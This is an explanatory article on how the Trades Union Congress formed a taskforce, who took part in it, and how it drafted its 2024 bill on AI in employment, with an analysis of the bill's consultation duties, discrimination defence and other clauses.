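# The Trades Union Congress AI taskforce: how it was formed, who took part and how it drafted a bill

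## Why the TUC set up the taskforce and what it was asked to do

In September 2023 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of most trade unions in England and Wales, set up a taskforce to draft a law on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) at work. Two barristers wrote the text, a research centre at the University of Cambridge ran the secretariat, and an advisory committee of unions, researchers, professional and industry bodies and MPs commented on successive drafts. The TUC published the finished draft, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill, in April 2024, but Parliament has not enacted it.

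The TUC began in Manchester in 1868. According to the Science Museum Group's short history, *Trades Union Congress*, it has played a part in the political wing of the labour movement without affiliating to the Labour Party. When the taskforce started, the TUC had 48 member unions and about 5.5 million members. It now has 47 unions and 5.3 million members, according to its *What we do*.

Delegates from the member unions set the TUC's policy at its annual Congress each September by voting on motions that unions have submitted. According to the TUC, a 56-member General Council oversees the work between Congresses, and an Executive Committee drawn from that council meets monthly to carry out policy. The TUC's rules also require the General Council to "initiate such legislation as Congress may direct". The TUC cannot put a bill before Parliament itself, so in practice it writes proposals and tries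 to persuade ministers or MPs to take them up.

### Algorithmic management

The taskforce dealt with algorithmic management, which is the use of software to do a manager's work, such as hiring, allocating tasks to, rating, disciplining or dismissing people. *Written Evidence by the Trades Union Congress (HRW0055)*, which the TUC sent to Parliament in March 2023, describes a process that starts with surveillance. Devices and programs collect data about a worker, an algorithm processes it, and the system produces a decision about the worker or some other output meant to change how the worker behaves.

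A human being may still sign off the decision, but Robin Allen and Dee Masters, the barristers who later drafted the bill, thought that it was often automatic in practice. In *Technology Managing People*, a legal report for the TUC, Allen and Masters (2021) pointed out that people who handle such outputs all day stop examining them, and that others assume the machine is right.

Workers had told the TUC about absence-management software that wrongly recorded people as improperly absent, which triggered performance procedures against them. In the best-known hiring case, Amazon scrapped a tool for sifting CVs that had learned from past hires, most of them men, and marked down applications from women. The Labour MP Mick Whitley described the case to the House of Commons in May 2023, in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers’ Rights)* (2023).

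It is harder to say how common any of this was in Britain. In the TUC's survey report of November 2020, *Technology managing people*, 22 per cent of respondents said they had experience of such technology in absence management, 15 per cent in performance ratings and 14 per cent in work allocation. But 89 per cent said that these tools might be in use at their workplace without their knowing, or that they were not sure. The TUC inferred that the true figures were probably much higher. That is plausible, but the same uncertainty means that the survey could not measure use well and is better evidence of how little workers knew.

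### From a Congress motion to a manifesto

The TUC's mandate to seek a law dates from 2019. Delegates at that year's Congress in Brighton passed a motion on new technology from Prospect, a union for professional and technical staff, as Prospect's *Tech workers need a collective voice* reported. Among many other things, the motion told the TUC to lobby for "new legislation and enforcement on fair use of algorithms" in workplace decisions. It also called for collective agreements on technology, union representation on government bodies and a Future of Work Commission.

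The TUC then began a project on AI in the employment relationship. A working group led by the TUC policy officer Mary Towers assisted the project and came to include representatives of 21 unions. The project first produced the 2020 survey, then the legal report by Allen and Masters. That report contains 15 conclusions about the state of the law. *The AI Bill project*, the TUC's account of the drafting, later condensed them into four gaps: transparency, discrimination, power over data, and worker voice.

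Allen and Masters found that British law gave workers no universal right to have an automated decision explained, and no recognised right to an explanation of their own case. They thought this also weakened most of the other protections, because workers can hardly challenge a decision if they cannot find out how it was made.

The Equality Act 2010 forbids employers to apply a "provision, criterion or practice" that puts a protected group at a disadvantage, unless they can justify it. Allen and Masters argued that the Act already covered biased software, because an algorithm or its training data would count as such a practice, although no court had yet ruled on the point. But it was hard to prove a case, or to know whether the bias came from the developer, the seller or the employer. They therefore recommended that in claims about high-risk systems the employer should have to prove from the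 outset that no discrimination had occurred. Under the existing rule, the worker must first present evidence of discrimination.

An employer may process personal data where this is "necessary" for the employment contract, but the law did not define "necessary" closely enough to stop employers from bringing nearly everything under it. Workers' rights to object to processing and to refuse a fully automated decision depend on which legal ground the employer relies on. Workers could not enforce data protection law in an employment tribunal, the cheap and accessible route for most workplace claims. No statute obliged employers to bargain with unions over the introduction of AI.

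Allen and Masters made 17 recommendations. They considered a new Act on AI but advised the TUC against making it the overall strategy, although the TUC's taskforce later drafted a bill. They reasoned that parliamentary time was short, existing law could already do a good deal, and British employment law had always grown by additions to what was there. They preferred amendments, perhaps through an Employment Bill that the government had promised in 2019, together with collective bargaining and guidance from bodies such as Acas, the public conciliation service. They accepted that a campaign for a dedicated Act might draw more public attention to the subject, and they left the choice to the TUC.

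The TUC launched the legal report in March 2021 together with a short manifesto, *Dignity at Work and the AI Revolution*, and asked political parties, employers and technology companies to sign up to the manifesto. Its legal proposals follow the barristers' recommendations closely, in places almost word for word. They include a duty to consult unions before employers introduce high-risk systems, a right to human review of high-risk decisions, a register of the systems in use, the reversed burden of proof, and a right to disconnect from work. The TUC wanted "high-risk" to be defined by the effect on the worker, and as broadly as possible without covering harmless uses.

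### The white paper and Whitley's bill

On 29 March 2023 the UK government set out its own policy in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The paper listed five principles for AI in every sector: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the means to contest a decision and obtain redress. Existing regulators would apply the principles, which would have no statutory force at first. Ministers expected to introduce a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to them later, but only if the voluntary arrangement proved inadequate.

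The TUC called this a "dismal failure" at a conference on AI at work that it held in London in April. It also objected to the government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which it believed would weaken workers' existing safeguards against automated decisions. The conference speakers included the Conservative MP David Davis, Allen, and people from the trade body TechUK, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Institute for the Future of Work. All of them, or their organisations, took part in the drafting a few months later.

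Whitley introduced a bill of his own on 17 May. The UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers' Rights) Bill* records it as a private member's bill under the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech asking leave to bring in a bill. Such bills seldom become law. Whitley drew on the manifesto for its main measures: consultation before AI comes into a workplace, human review, compulsory equality audits, the reversed burden of proof and the right to disconnect. Much of the bill would have amended existing law, namely the Data Protection Act 2018 and the Employment Rights Act 1996.

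The bill had not been printed when Whitley spoke. According to Hansard, he told the House that he was "realistic about its chances of becoming law" and hoped to start a conversation. The Commons agreed without a vote to let him introduce the bill and scheduled its second reading for 24 November, but it never reached that stage. It still showed that the manifesto could be written as legislation, and the TUC later named it as an inspiration for the taskforce.

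### The remit

The TUC announced the taskforce on Monday 4 September 2023, six days before that year's Congress opened in Liverpool. The taskforce's main job was to draft new protections to fill the gaps in employment law. It would publish an "AI and Employment Bill" early in 2024 and then lobby for it to become law. The TUC promised benefits to employers as well as employees, and named an advisory committee with members from well beyond the unions.

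By the time that committee first met, on 21 September, the main choices had been made. The bill would be a full statute, it would cover only the use of AI in employment, and its policy would build on the manifesto. The TUC was explicit that the policy in the finished bill was its own and did not commit the other organisations on the committee. Those organisations could still influence a great deal, since a manifesto line such as "a right to human review" leaves open who may use the right, when, and what happens if an employer refuses.

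The remit was based on the assumption that existing employment rights were insufficient, but at least one participant treated this as an open question. Ben Willmott, head of policy at the CIPD, the professional body for human resources, said in HR magazine's *TUC launches AI taskforce to safeguard workers’ rights* that employers and policymakers needed to understand the risks, including whether the current framework of employment rights was sufficient.

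Instead of setting up a taskforce, the TUC could have commissioned another report or concentrated on bargaining. But by 2023 it already had a survey, a legal analysis and a manifesto, and another such document would have added little. Unions can negotiate agreements about AI without Parliament, and the TUC's *Work and the AI Revolution* lists guides that teach union representatives how these systems work and how to negotiate over them. However, such agreements require an employer willing to deal with a union, and most British workers do not belong to one. The UK government's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026) puts membership at 22.4 per cent of employees in 2025.

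Amending bills already before Parliament would have followed the barristers' 2021 advice most closely. The data protection bill was an obvious candidate, and the TUC was already lobbying against parts of it. But rules on dismissal or a duty to consult unions would have fitted poorly in a bill about data protection.

The launch announcement does not mention the earlier advice or explain the change. The best explanation is probably the tactical argument Allen and Masters had conceded in 2021, that a complete bill could at least force a discussion of particular rights while ministers opposed early legislation. The TUC has since said something similar, describing the bill as translating widely shared principles into "concrete rights and obligations".

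### The case for a statute and the case for waiting

The TUC's reasons in September were mostly about delay. It said that AI was already influencing who got hired and fired, that employers were buying systems without knowing whether they discriminated, and that both employers and workers wanted certainty. It also warned that Britain could become an "international outlier". According to HR magazine, a cross-party committee of MPs had said days earlier that other jurisdictions' rules might become the default if Britain did not move quickly.

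The TUC's *Consultation response to AI White Paper* gave three foreign examples: the White House's non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, Canada's compulsory impact assessments, and the EU's AI Act, which was still in draft and covered far more than employment. None was the kind of workplace statute that the taskforce was to write.

Gina Neff, the Cambridge academic who co-chaired the advisory committee, made a different argument. "AI safety isn't just a challenge for the future", she said in the TUC announcement, and it was not only a technical problem, because employers and workers were facing it now. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, was to host an international AI summit that autumn. Computer Weekly's *TUC launches AI taskforce for workers’ rights and societal benefit* gives the place as Bletchley Park. If an unfair dismissal by software is a safety failure, the people affected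 have a claim to be at a safety summit, and the taskforce asked for workers' groups and the wider voluntary sector to be invited alongside business. Neff's argument does less to show whether Britain needed a statute, since safety was also the first of the government's five principles.

UK ministers agreed that the existing patchwork of law left businesses uncertain and could damage public trust, but they argued in the white paper that rigid new requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond as the technology changed. They said regulators knew their own sectors and could fit the principles to each use of AI, whereas a general rule might treat trivial and dangerous uses alike. They also argued that waiting would show whether legislation was needed at all.

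The TUC called the context-specific approach sensible, and said the right way to apply it to employment was through employment law. Its main objection concerned enforcement. It predicted that companies would drop voluntary commitments once these got in the way of a profitable product, and said that regulators were short of money and staff. It noted that the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, had decided 84 matters in the previous year, while employment tribunals in England and Wales had produced 11,155 judgments. The figures are not directly comparable, because tribunals hear every sort of employment dispute, but they may help explain why the TUC wanted rights that a worker could take to a tribunal.

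Ministers and the TUC both relied largely on forecasts, because ministers had no trial of the voluntary principles to cite and the TUC had no evidence from a British statute on AI at work. They were closer on the possible duty on regulators than the language used in April suggested. The TUC called the duty a step in the right direction, provided that regulators also received the powers, money and expertise to act on it.

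## Who led, drafted and advised

The taskforce was small, and the outside organisations and MPs sat only on its advisory committee. Reports from the time often treat the taskforce and the committee as one body, which makes some participants look more responsible for the bill than they were. The TUC's working group of unions could also comment on the drafts.

### The taskforce

According to the TUC, the taskforce consisted of the TUC, the AI Law Consultancy (Allen and Masters's practice at the barristers' chambers Cloisters) and the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a Cambridge research centre.

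The TUC led the work and decided the policy. Allen, who is a King's Counsel (a senior barrister), and Masters turned that policy into clauses. In their 2021 legal report, they had identified the gaps in the law that these clauses were meant to fill. Local Government Lawyer's *UK labour market risks becoming a “wild west”* names two other Cloisters barristers, Grace Corby and Jon Cook, as their assistants.

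Tom Lacey of the Minderoo Centre provided the secretariat. The centre's influence on the text is less clear. The TUC thanked it for help with "the administration of the project", while the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI* (2024) describes the bill as "co-produced" by all three organisations. The copyright line in the TUC's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (2024) names only the TUC, Allen and Masters. This is weak evidence of who contributed ideas, but it fits the TUC's more modest description of the centre's role.

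Mary Towers led the union working group and was also deputy chair and secretary. The Royal Academy of Engineering introduced Towers as the leader of the TUC's whole project on managing people with AI. Towers was therefore probably the main link between the barristers, the committee and the unions.

### The advisory committee

Members of the Special Advisory Committee received the latest draft before each of three meetings. They could comment in writing or at the meeting, and the barristers revised the text afterwards. The TUC mentions no votes in its account of the process, and no requirement that members approve the result. Members could persuade the taskforce to change a clause, but apparently could not block one.

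Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, and Gina Neff, then executive director of the Minderoo Centre, co-chaired the committee. Both came from organisations in the taskforce, so the committee gave advice but was not an independent reviewer of the draft.

Some accounts say instead that Bell and Neff chaired the taskforce. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy announced in September 2023 that Neff would "co-chair the new taskforce", although Neff, quoted in the same announcement, spoke of co-chairing the "Advisory Group". HR magazine said the committee would lead the taskforce, and Personnel Today's *AI taskforce launched to address gaps in law* listed the committee's organisations and MPs as taskforce members. Computer Weekly distinguished the committee from the taskforce. The TUC's own announcement made the two easy to confuse, because it said the taskforce would "bring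 together" specialists in law, technology, politics, HR and the voluntary sector, which describes the committee better.

Prospect's *TUC launches draft AI Bill to ensure worker voice on AI* (2024) states that the union "contributed to drafting the Bill" through the committee, and Computer Weekly's *TUC publishes legislative proposal to protect workers from AI* describes the campaign group Connected by Data as "involved in drafting". Both phrases most likely refer to commenting on drafts that Allen and Masters had written.

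### The two membership lists

The TUC listed the committee's members when it launched the taskforce in September 2023 and again when it published the bill in April 2024. The second list has six more organisations and no longer names the MPs.

| Member | What it is | September 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication Workers Union (CWU) | Union for postal, telecoms and technology workers | Yes | Yes, as "CWU/UTAW", with its technology branch, United Tech and Allied Workers |
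| Community | Union with roots in the steel industry | Yes | Yes |
| GMB | General union | Yes | Yes |
| Prospect | Union for professional and technical staff | Yes | Yes |
| Usdaw | Union for shop and distribution workers | Yes | Yes |
| techUK | Trade body for technology companies | Yes | Yes |
| CIPD | Professional body for human resources | Yes | Yes |
| British Computer Society (BCS) | Professional body for computing | Yes | Yes |
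| Ada Lovelace Institute | Research institute on data, AI and society | Yes | Yes |
| University of Oxford | University | Yes | Yes |
| Alan Turing Institute | National institute for data science and AI | No | Yes |
| Connected by Data | Group campaigning for communities to have a say over data | No | Yes |
| UKBlackTech | Group promoting ethnic diversity in technology | No | Yes |
| Institute for the Future of Work | Research institute on technology and work | No | Yes |
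| RAI UK | Responsible AI UK, a publicly funded research programme | No | Yes |
| University of Cambridge | University, home of the Minderoo Centre | No | Yes |
| MPs | Members of the House of Commons | David Davis (Conservative), Darren Jones and Mick Whitley (Labour), Chris Stephens (Scottish National Party) | "Cross-party MPs", unnamed |

Some participants that appear only on the second list may have been involved earlier. Cambridge is missing from the first list although Neff was a co-chair from the start, so the TUC may have counted differently the second time. It is unclear whether all four MPs stayed to the end. Davis was a former chair of the all-party parliamentary group on the future of work, according to the TUC's *Government is failing to protect workers from being “exploited” by new AI technologies* (2023). He is a Conservative and took part while his party was in government.

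Few of the organisations' representatives are known by name, but in Usdaw's *AI task force is launched by the TUC* (2023), the union's general secretary, Paddy Lillis, said that Chris Morris would serve on the taskforce and had played a leading part in developing Usdaw's own manifesto on AI. Spokespeople for other organisations commented on the taskforce or the finished bill, but they may not have been the people who attended the meetings.

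### Business and the other unions

The six organisations added in the second list were all universities, research bodies, or campaigning and diversity groups, and none represented employers. Unions' share of the listed organisations therefore fell from half to just under a third.

That left techUK and the CIPD as the closest thing to representatives of business. techUK's members include companies that develop and sell AI systems. They are also employers, but most employers the bill would have covered are in other industries, such as retail, logistics and health care. The CIPD's members are individual HR professionals, many of whom would have had to apply the new rules. The CIPD has since asked the government to work with it "and other employer organisations", so it evidently sees itself as speaking for employers to some extent.

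Neither list includes a general employers' confederation, such as the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), or any individual company. *A Worker Friendly Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the TUC's voice published by the Involvement and Participation Association, a body promoting cooperation at work, describes the bill as "drawn up with lawyers, tech experts and employers". That is accurate only if techUK and the CIPD count as employers. It is not clear whether the TUC invited the CBI. The CBI was interested in the subject by 2026, when its *Tell us how new workplace monitoring rules could affect your business* asked firms to help shape its response to a government consultation.

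The TUC did not need employers' agreement to write its own bill. But the draft would have made employers assess risks, keep registers and explain decisions, and a supermarket or delivery company could have told the barristers which of these duties would be hard to carry out. Such a company's support would also have been more useful with ministers than another research institute's, because ministers said they were worried about the burden on business.

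Most TUC unions, including the two largest, Unite and UNISON, were not on the committee either. Unions could also contribute through the working group. The TUC sent all the paperwork to the 21 unions in the group and invited written comments, though membership of the group did not give them seats at the committee's meetings. The TUC's account of the drafting does not name the 21 unions, so it is uncertain whether Unite or UNISON belonged to the group or sent comments. Both were large enough to have seats on the TUC's General Council, whose Executive Committee approved the bill for publication, so they had some access to that decision.

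Smaller unions outside the committee publicised the bill. Aegis the Union, which organises in financial services, sent an assistant general secretary to the launch and linked the bill to its own campaign at the previous year's Congress. Nautilus Federation publicised the bill to maritime workers in *TUC creates draft bill to ensure worker protections* (2024). This is evidence that affiliates were interested, but not that either union commented on a draft.

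### What membership committed an organisation to

The TUC said the policy in the bill was its own, apart from any exceptions that were "explicitly stated". The list could therefore include an organisation that attended all three meetings but had its advice rejected.

This arrangement made it easier to recruit members that would have struggled to sign up to a union's legislative programme, including a trade body and publicly funded research institutes. It also means that the list shows who was consulted but is not evidence that they agreed on the bill. Members' views of the bill have to be found in what they said separately.

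Willmott told HR magazine that the CIPD joined because it wanted to inform any future legislation, and that it would use what it learned to improve its guidance to members. In a later review of its policy work, the CIPD called itself "an adviser" to the TUC and valued the project as an early chance to discuss AI with unions and with Justin Madders, by then the employment rights minister. It did not say whether it agreed with the bill.

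### Members who praised the bill

Three people from outside organisations on the committee's list endorsed the bill in the TUC's launch release, *UK is “losing race against time” to regulate AI in the workplace* (2024). Adam Leon Smith, a fellow of BCS, called it "a balanced framework" that would protect workers and guide employers. Anna Thomas, co-director of the Institute for the Future of Work, said it would keep Britain in line with regulation abroad, and singled out collective access to data and continuing impact assessments as likely to help innovation. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, who has since joined the TUC, said it turned values and principles into "actionable rights and responsibilities".

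Connected by Data's *AI and Employment Bill* goes further and calls the draft "the best-in-class approach to regulating algorithmic management". These are informed opinions, but two of the three organisations, Connected by Data and the Institute for the Future of Work, were not on the September list. BCS was the only original non-union member quoted in the release.

The release does not quote techUK or the CIPD, but it also does not quote the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute or any of the committee's five unions. The omission is therefore not evidence of dissent. Prospect clearly supported the bill. It reported that its general secretary, Mike Clancy, said at the launch event that existing law was "particularly inadequate in terms of countering management prerogative", meaning managers' power to decide alone. Clancy also wanted unions to train representatives who could discuss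 technology confidently with employers.

The unions did not get everything they wanted from the project. When the taskforce started, Usdaw asked for safeguards against discrimination, a right to disconnect from work, and access to retraining for workers whose jobs were changing. The TUC's summary of the bill includes the first two among the key provisions but not retraining, probably because the taskforce dealt with management by software rather than jobs lost to automation. Lillis had complained that employers found it "too easy and too cheap" to make workers redundant when they automated.

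### Where members differed on consultation

The bill would give unions a legal right to be consulted before an employer introduces a high-risk system, and every 12 months afterwards. The TUC modelled this right on collective redundancy law, which requires employers planning to dismiss 20 or more people at one establishment to consult the workers' representatives first.

In June 2025 the Institute for the Future of Work backed a similar duty by supporting amendments that the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed to the government's wide-ranging Employment Rights Bill, which contained no such rules on AI. These were probing amendments, which peers use mainly to make ministers explain their position. The text in the institute's *Employment Rights Bill Probing Amendments* (2025) would have made employers assess the risks of an AI system before using it, repeat the assessment at least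 once a year, and consult the "individuals, groups and authorised representatives" it was likely to affect. This was close to the TUC's scheme, but it provided for consultation only as part of the assessment, whereas the TUC's draft also gave unions a separate right.

techUK was initially positive about the Employment Rights Bill. In techUK's *What does the Employment Rights Bill mean for the tech sector*, written when the government published it, the trade body welcomed the inclusion of many of its own recommendations. By April 2025 it was asking ministers to reconsider parts of the bill. techUK (2025) called collective consultation broadly positive but doubted that large employers with many sites could always do it meaningfully. It opposed raising the maximum award for failing to consult on redundancies from 90 to 180 days' pay, and argued that small firms lacked the resources to deal with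 union access to workplaces.

None of this was about the TUC's AI bill, but it is relevant because the TUC had copied the bill's consultation right from the redundancy rules that techUK considered hard for large employers to follow. A company that struggles to track redundancies across its sites might also struggle to track software that local managers buy. techUK's members have been more receptive to openness about AI when it is voluntary. According to techUK, members at a March 2026 workshop with two government departments stressed honest, plain-language communication with staff and saw the tools that officials were developing as a useful start. But they did not want "complicated bureaucratic hurdles", which they thought would hurt small businesses most.

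The CIPD has been cautious about new employment law but has not opposed it outright. In evidence of December 2024, it welcomed the opportunity offered by the Employment Rights Bill but asked the government for meaningful consultation on such a large and hurried package. It also cited its own research, which found that Britain, with its lighter regulation, had labour market outcomes no worse on most indicators than those of more strictly regulated countries. It later raised concerns about the bill's changes to trade union recognition, the process by which an employer comes to accept a union as a bargaining partner.

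The CIPD reported in January 2025 that six in ten of the more than 1,500 people it polled would trust AI to inform important decisions at work but not to make them. The TUC bill is stricter than that distinction implies because it covers high-risk decisions that AI supports as well as those it makes.

The CWU has continued to argue against intrusive monitoring. In October 2026 the CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026) summarised the union's evidence from the postal, telecoms, technology and financial sectors. The union argued that monitoring damaged workers' health and their trust in management, and that this also harmed employers through sickness absence and staff turnover. The union was partly appealing to employers' own interests, and employers were the least represented group on the committee.

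## How the bill was drafted, September 2023 to April 2024

According to the TUC, whose account of the project is the main source for this process, each of the committee's three rounds followed the same steps. The taskforce circulated the current draft and collected written comments, and members also commented in person at Congress House, the TUC's London headquarters. Allen and Masters then amended the text, and the taskforce sent it out again.

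The unions in the TUC's AI working group received the same papers, including some unions that had no seat on the committee. Alison Roche of UNISON was a member of the group in 2021, when Allen and Masters thanked her and other members for help with their legal report. UNISON therefore probably received the drafts, but it is unclear whether it commented on them.

| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
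|---|---|---|
| 4 September 2023 | The TUC announces the taskforce | – |
| 21 September 2023 | First committee meeting | 17 |
| 23 November 2023 | Second committee meeting | 63 |
| 6 February 2024 | Third committee meeting | 75 |
| 20 February 2024 | The barristers produce the final draft | 14 |
| 5 March 2024 | The TUC's Executive Committee approves the bill for publication | 14 |
| 18 April 2024 | The TUC publishes the bill and holds a launch event | 44 |

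The TUC gives the dates of the meetings but not when it sent out the drafts, so members may have had days or weeks to read each one. It also gives no details of the Executive Committee's discussion. The TUC spent some of the six weeks between approval and publication preparing the launch, for which YouGov polled working adults on 4 and 5 April.

### Starting from a lawyers' draft

Members received a draft before every meeting, including the first, so the barristers had a text ready within 17 days of the launch. They had probably started before the launch, since Cloisters said in April 2024 that Allen and Masters had worked on the bill with the TUC and the Minderoo Centre "over the past year". Taken literally, that puts the start in the spring of 2023, around the time of Whitley's bill.

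Starting from a draft made the discussion more specific. The TUC observed that principles such as transparency and consultation attract nearly universal support, so a general discussion of them might have produced easy agreement and little guidance for the barristers. People are more likely to disagree about wording. For example, the bill covers decisions "taken or supported by" an AI system. The words "or supported by" bring in a recruiter who reads a shortlist ranked by software, and an employer might reasonably object to them. Designing a whole statute in three meetings would also have been hard without a draft.

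The disadvantage is that a draft settles many questions before anyone has commented. A member who preferred a code of practice, or rules for companies that sell AI systems, would have had to argue against a nearly complete scheme of employment rights. Organisations with their own lawyers could also respond more easily to a long legal text.

The TUC had already asked workers and unions open questions through its 2020 survey and the working group. It had done less of this with employers, so the committee's business and professional members probably lost the most from the choice. They might have used an open first meeting to explain how companies buy and run these systems.

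### What the bill contains

The finished bill has 52 clauses in 13 parts. Parts 1 and 2 set its scope and define its terms, above all the "high-risk" decision, meaning one that could have legal or similarly significant effects on a worker, employee or jobseeker. Part 3 requires employers to assess the risks of systems used for such decisions, consult staff, keep a register, explain decisions on request and have a person reconsider them. Part 4 prohibits emotion recognition technology in high-risk decisions that are likely to harm the person concerned, and Part 5 reverses the burden of proof in discrimination claims about AI. Part 6 creates a right for employees to disconnect outside working hours. Part 7 makes it automatically unfair to dismiss an employee through unfair reliance on a high-risk AI decision, even in the first days of a job. Part 8 gives unions access to data about their members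 and a right to be consulted, Part 9 deals with auditing, and Part 10 requires regulators to apply principles taken largely from the government's white paper. Part 11 allows tribunals to award compensation when an employer ignores their recommendations, and Part 12 permits controlled trials of new systems. Part 13 delays the scheme until two years after enactment, unless ministers bring parts of it in sooner.

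Clause 21 of the bill would permit emotion recognition in the workplace when it is not to anyone's detriment, although the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy said in publicity that the bill would ban it "outright".

### The duty to consult unions

The drafting added to the TUC's earlier demand for a duty to consult unions. In its 2021 manifesto, the TUC set out this duty in one sentence, which covered high-risk systems deployed directly or through a third party. Whitley's version, as recorded in Hansard, was broader and would have required employers to consult employees as well as their unions.

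At the taskforce's launch, the TUC asked for a duty to consult unions on "high risk" and "intrusive" AI. It used the same sentence when it published the bill, in *UK is “losing race against time” to regulate AI in the workplace*, which listed the duty first among the new rights. The sentence did not specify whom an employer should consult if it did not recognise a union, when consultation should start, what the employer must disclose or what would happen if it refused.

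Clause 39 requires an employer that recognises a union to consult its representatives. Other employers must consult representatives chosen by the staff, so the duty is wider than the slogan suggests. The employer must start consulting at least a month before it uses AI for high-risk decisions, and must consult again every 12 months while that use continues. It must aim for agreement, but the union has no veto. The clause covers only high-risk decisions and does not use the word "intrusive".

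Suppose a supermarket with a recognised union has bought a CV-screening system from a software company and wants to start using it on 1 September. Recruitment is on the bill's list of activities presumed to be high-risk. The bill applies even if a human recruiter makes the final choice, because the system supports the decision.

The supermarket must first carry out a Workplace AI Risk Assessment under clause 14. The assessment must describe the system, its purpose, the data it uses, the logic behind its decisions and its "value chain", meaning the steps in building it, such as collecting and preparing the training data. It must also assess the risks to people's rights under equality, data protection, human rights and health and safety law, list measures meant to remove those risks, and explain how the supermarket will monitor accuracy. One risk with a CV tool is that it has learned to favour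 men, as Amazon's did.

Much of this information would have to come from the supplier, so clause 14 lets an employer leave out items that it is not reasonably practicable to include. The supermarket must complete the assessment before it uses the system, but clause 14 does not forbid it to go ahead with a risk it has identified and failed to remove. If it did so, it could still face a discrimination claim.

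Clause 15 then requires the supermarket to share the assessment with its staff, listen to their concerns and discuss how to remove or change anything harmful. It must have taken those concerns into account by 1 August, a month before the system starts. By the same date it must also have begun consulting the union under clause 39, and must give the union's representatives much the same information in writing. If they cannot agree, the supermarket may still start screening on 1 September. It has until 1 December to enter the system in its register, and must repeat the assessment and both consultations every year.

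However, clause 39 might not apply to this system. It requires consultation with representatives of "employees who may be affected", and most of the people whose CVs the supermarket screens are not its employees. A supermarket that used the system only for outside applicants could argue that no employees were affected. The union could reply that the employer must disclose how it will use jobseekers' data, which would make little sense if the clause did not cover recruitment. The union would have a much stronger case if existing staff applied for promotion through the same system. Clause 15 has a similar limit, because it covers the concerns of workers and employees but not jobseekers.

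Rejected applicants would have the right to look at the register, ask for a written explanation and ask a competent person to reconsider the decision, normally with an answer to each request within 28 days. But these rights apply after the decision, whereas consultation is meant to prevent a bad system from coming into use. The TUC's leading demand has a significant weakness because it does not clearly cover hiring, one of the uses of AI that the TUC had complained about most.

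The clause also contains a mistake. It would insert the duty into the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 as a new section 198C, but it allows complaints to a tribunal about breaches of sections 198A and 198B, existing sections that are not part of the new duty. Read literally, the clause would leave unions unable to enforce the duty. The barristers may have changed the numbering and missed these references. The TUC called the bill "ready to go" and said it met the standards of the UK law-making process. The published text also gives several compensation limits as "£xx", although ministers would have set those figures by regulation. The wrong references and the missing figures are both easy to correct.

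In the YouGov poll, 69 per cent of working adults agreed that employers should have to consult staff before introducing technology such as AI. This supports clause 15 more directly than clause 39, because the published result refers to consulting staff, not unions.

### Provisions that help employers

The bill has four main provisions that limit the burden on employers. If the committee's business and professional members changed the text, they may have influenced these provisions.

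The most important is a defence to discrimination claims. An employer might be unable to meet the reversed burden of proof if nobody can fully explain how its system works, so clause 29 gives it a defence if it did not create or modify the system, audited it for discrimination before use, and then monitored its safeguards against discriminatory use by staff. A tribunal would consider whether the employer had followed official guidance and technical standards, and whether an approved body had certified the system.

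In the explanatory notes published by the TUC, the barristers give the example of an employer that buys a system to assign staff to project teams. A woman complains that the system often gives her inferior projects because of her sex, and the employer cannot explain why it does so. If the employer has audited the system properly and reviews its effects each year, the defence succeeds and she loses her claim against the employer, even though it has not shown that the system treated her fairly. The supplier might still be liable, but she would have to pursue it separately.

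Even so, many employers would find the defence hard to use. They would have to audit the system "at each stage" of its value chain, which would require a lot of help from the supplier. An employer could not use the defence at all if it built its own CV tool, or if it bought a tool to screen applicants and later used it for a purpose it had not first planned, such as choosing staff for redundancy.

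In 2021, before the committee existed, Allen and Masters had recommended making everyone in the value chain liable for discrimination, with a defence for those who had taken reasonable steps. The TUC put this in its manifesto. The audit requirement is more specific than anything in the manifesto's version of the defence. A committee member may have suggested it, but there is no attribution in the notes.

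Employers could also try to prove that a decision was not high-risk, even if it was on the bill's list. The list covers most of what managers do, including setting pay, hours and performance ratings. According to the notes, it would cover a supermarket's system that set shift times from customer numbers and the weather, even if the system used no data about individual staff. It would not cover a factory's system for deciding how many bottles to make, provided this did not affect anyone's shifts.

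Ministers could issue guidance on what an employer might rely on to rebut the presumption. The barristers suggested in the notes that it could cover routine decisions under close human control, or processes agreed with a recognised union. The second suggestion would give employers a reason to negotiate. The broad approach to high-risk decisions again came from the manifesto, but the manifesto does not mention a rebuttable presumption.

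Clause 45 provides for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which developers can test a new system without following every rule. The barristers took the text from the EU's AI Act and cited the sandboxes run by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority as a precedent. The clause would mainly help technology companies, and techUK had an obvious interest in it. But it could also suspend workers' rights during a trial in a real workplace, and it does not require the developer to consult the staff or their union, which is surprising in a bill written for the TUC. Ministers could have dealt with this in the regulations needed to put the clause into effect.

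Finally, clause 46 would let ministers exempt businesses with fewer than ten employees from many of the rules, or modify those rules for them. This power covers risk assessments, direct consultation, the register, explanations, human reconsideration and the union right to data. It does not cover clause 39, so a shop with nine staff could be exempted from consulting them directly but still have to consult their representatives. The only reason given in the notes is that the power would protect such firms from an excessive burden. Nothing like it appears in the manifesto, so the committee is more likely to have suggested this power than the audit defence, though the barristers could easily have thought of it themselves.

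### What the committee changed

The committee's influence on particular clauses cannot be established, because no minutes, written comments or earlier drafts appear to be public. Computer Weekly reported that the committee had "shaped" the bill, and the TUC called its contributions "invaluable", but neither gave an example. Connected by Data describes itself as a special advisor to the project but does not say what it proposed.

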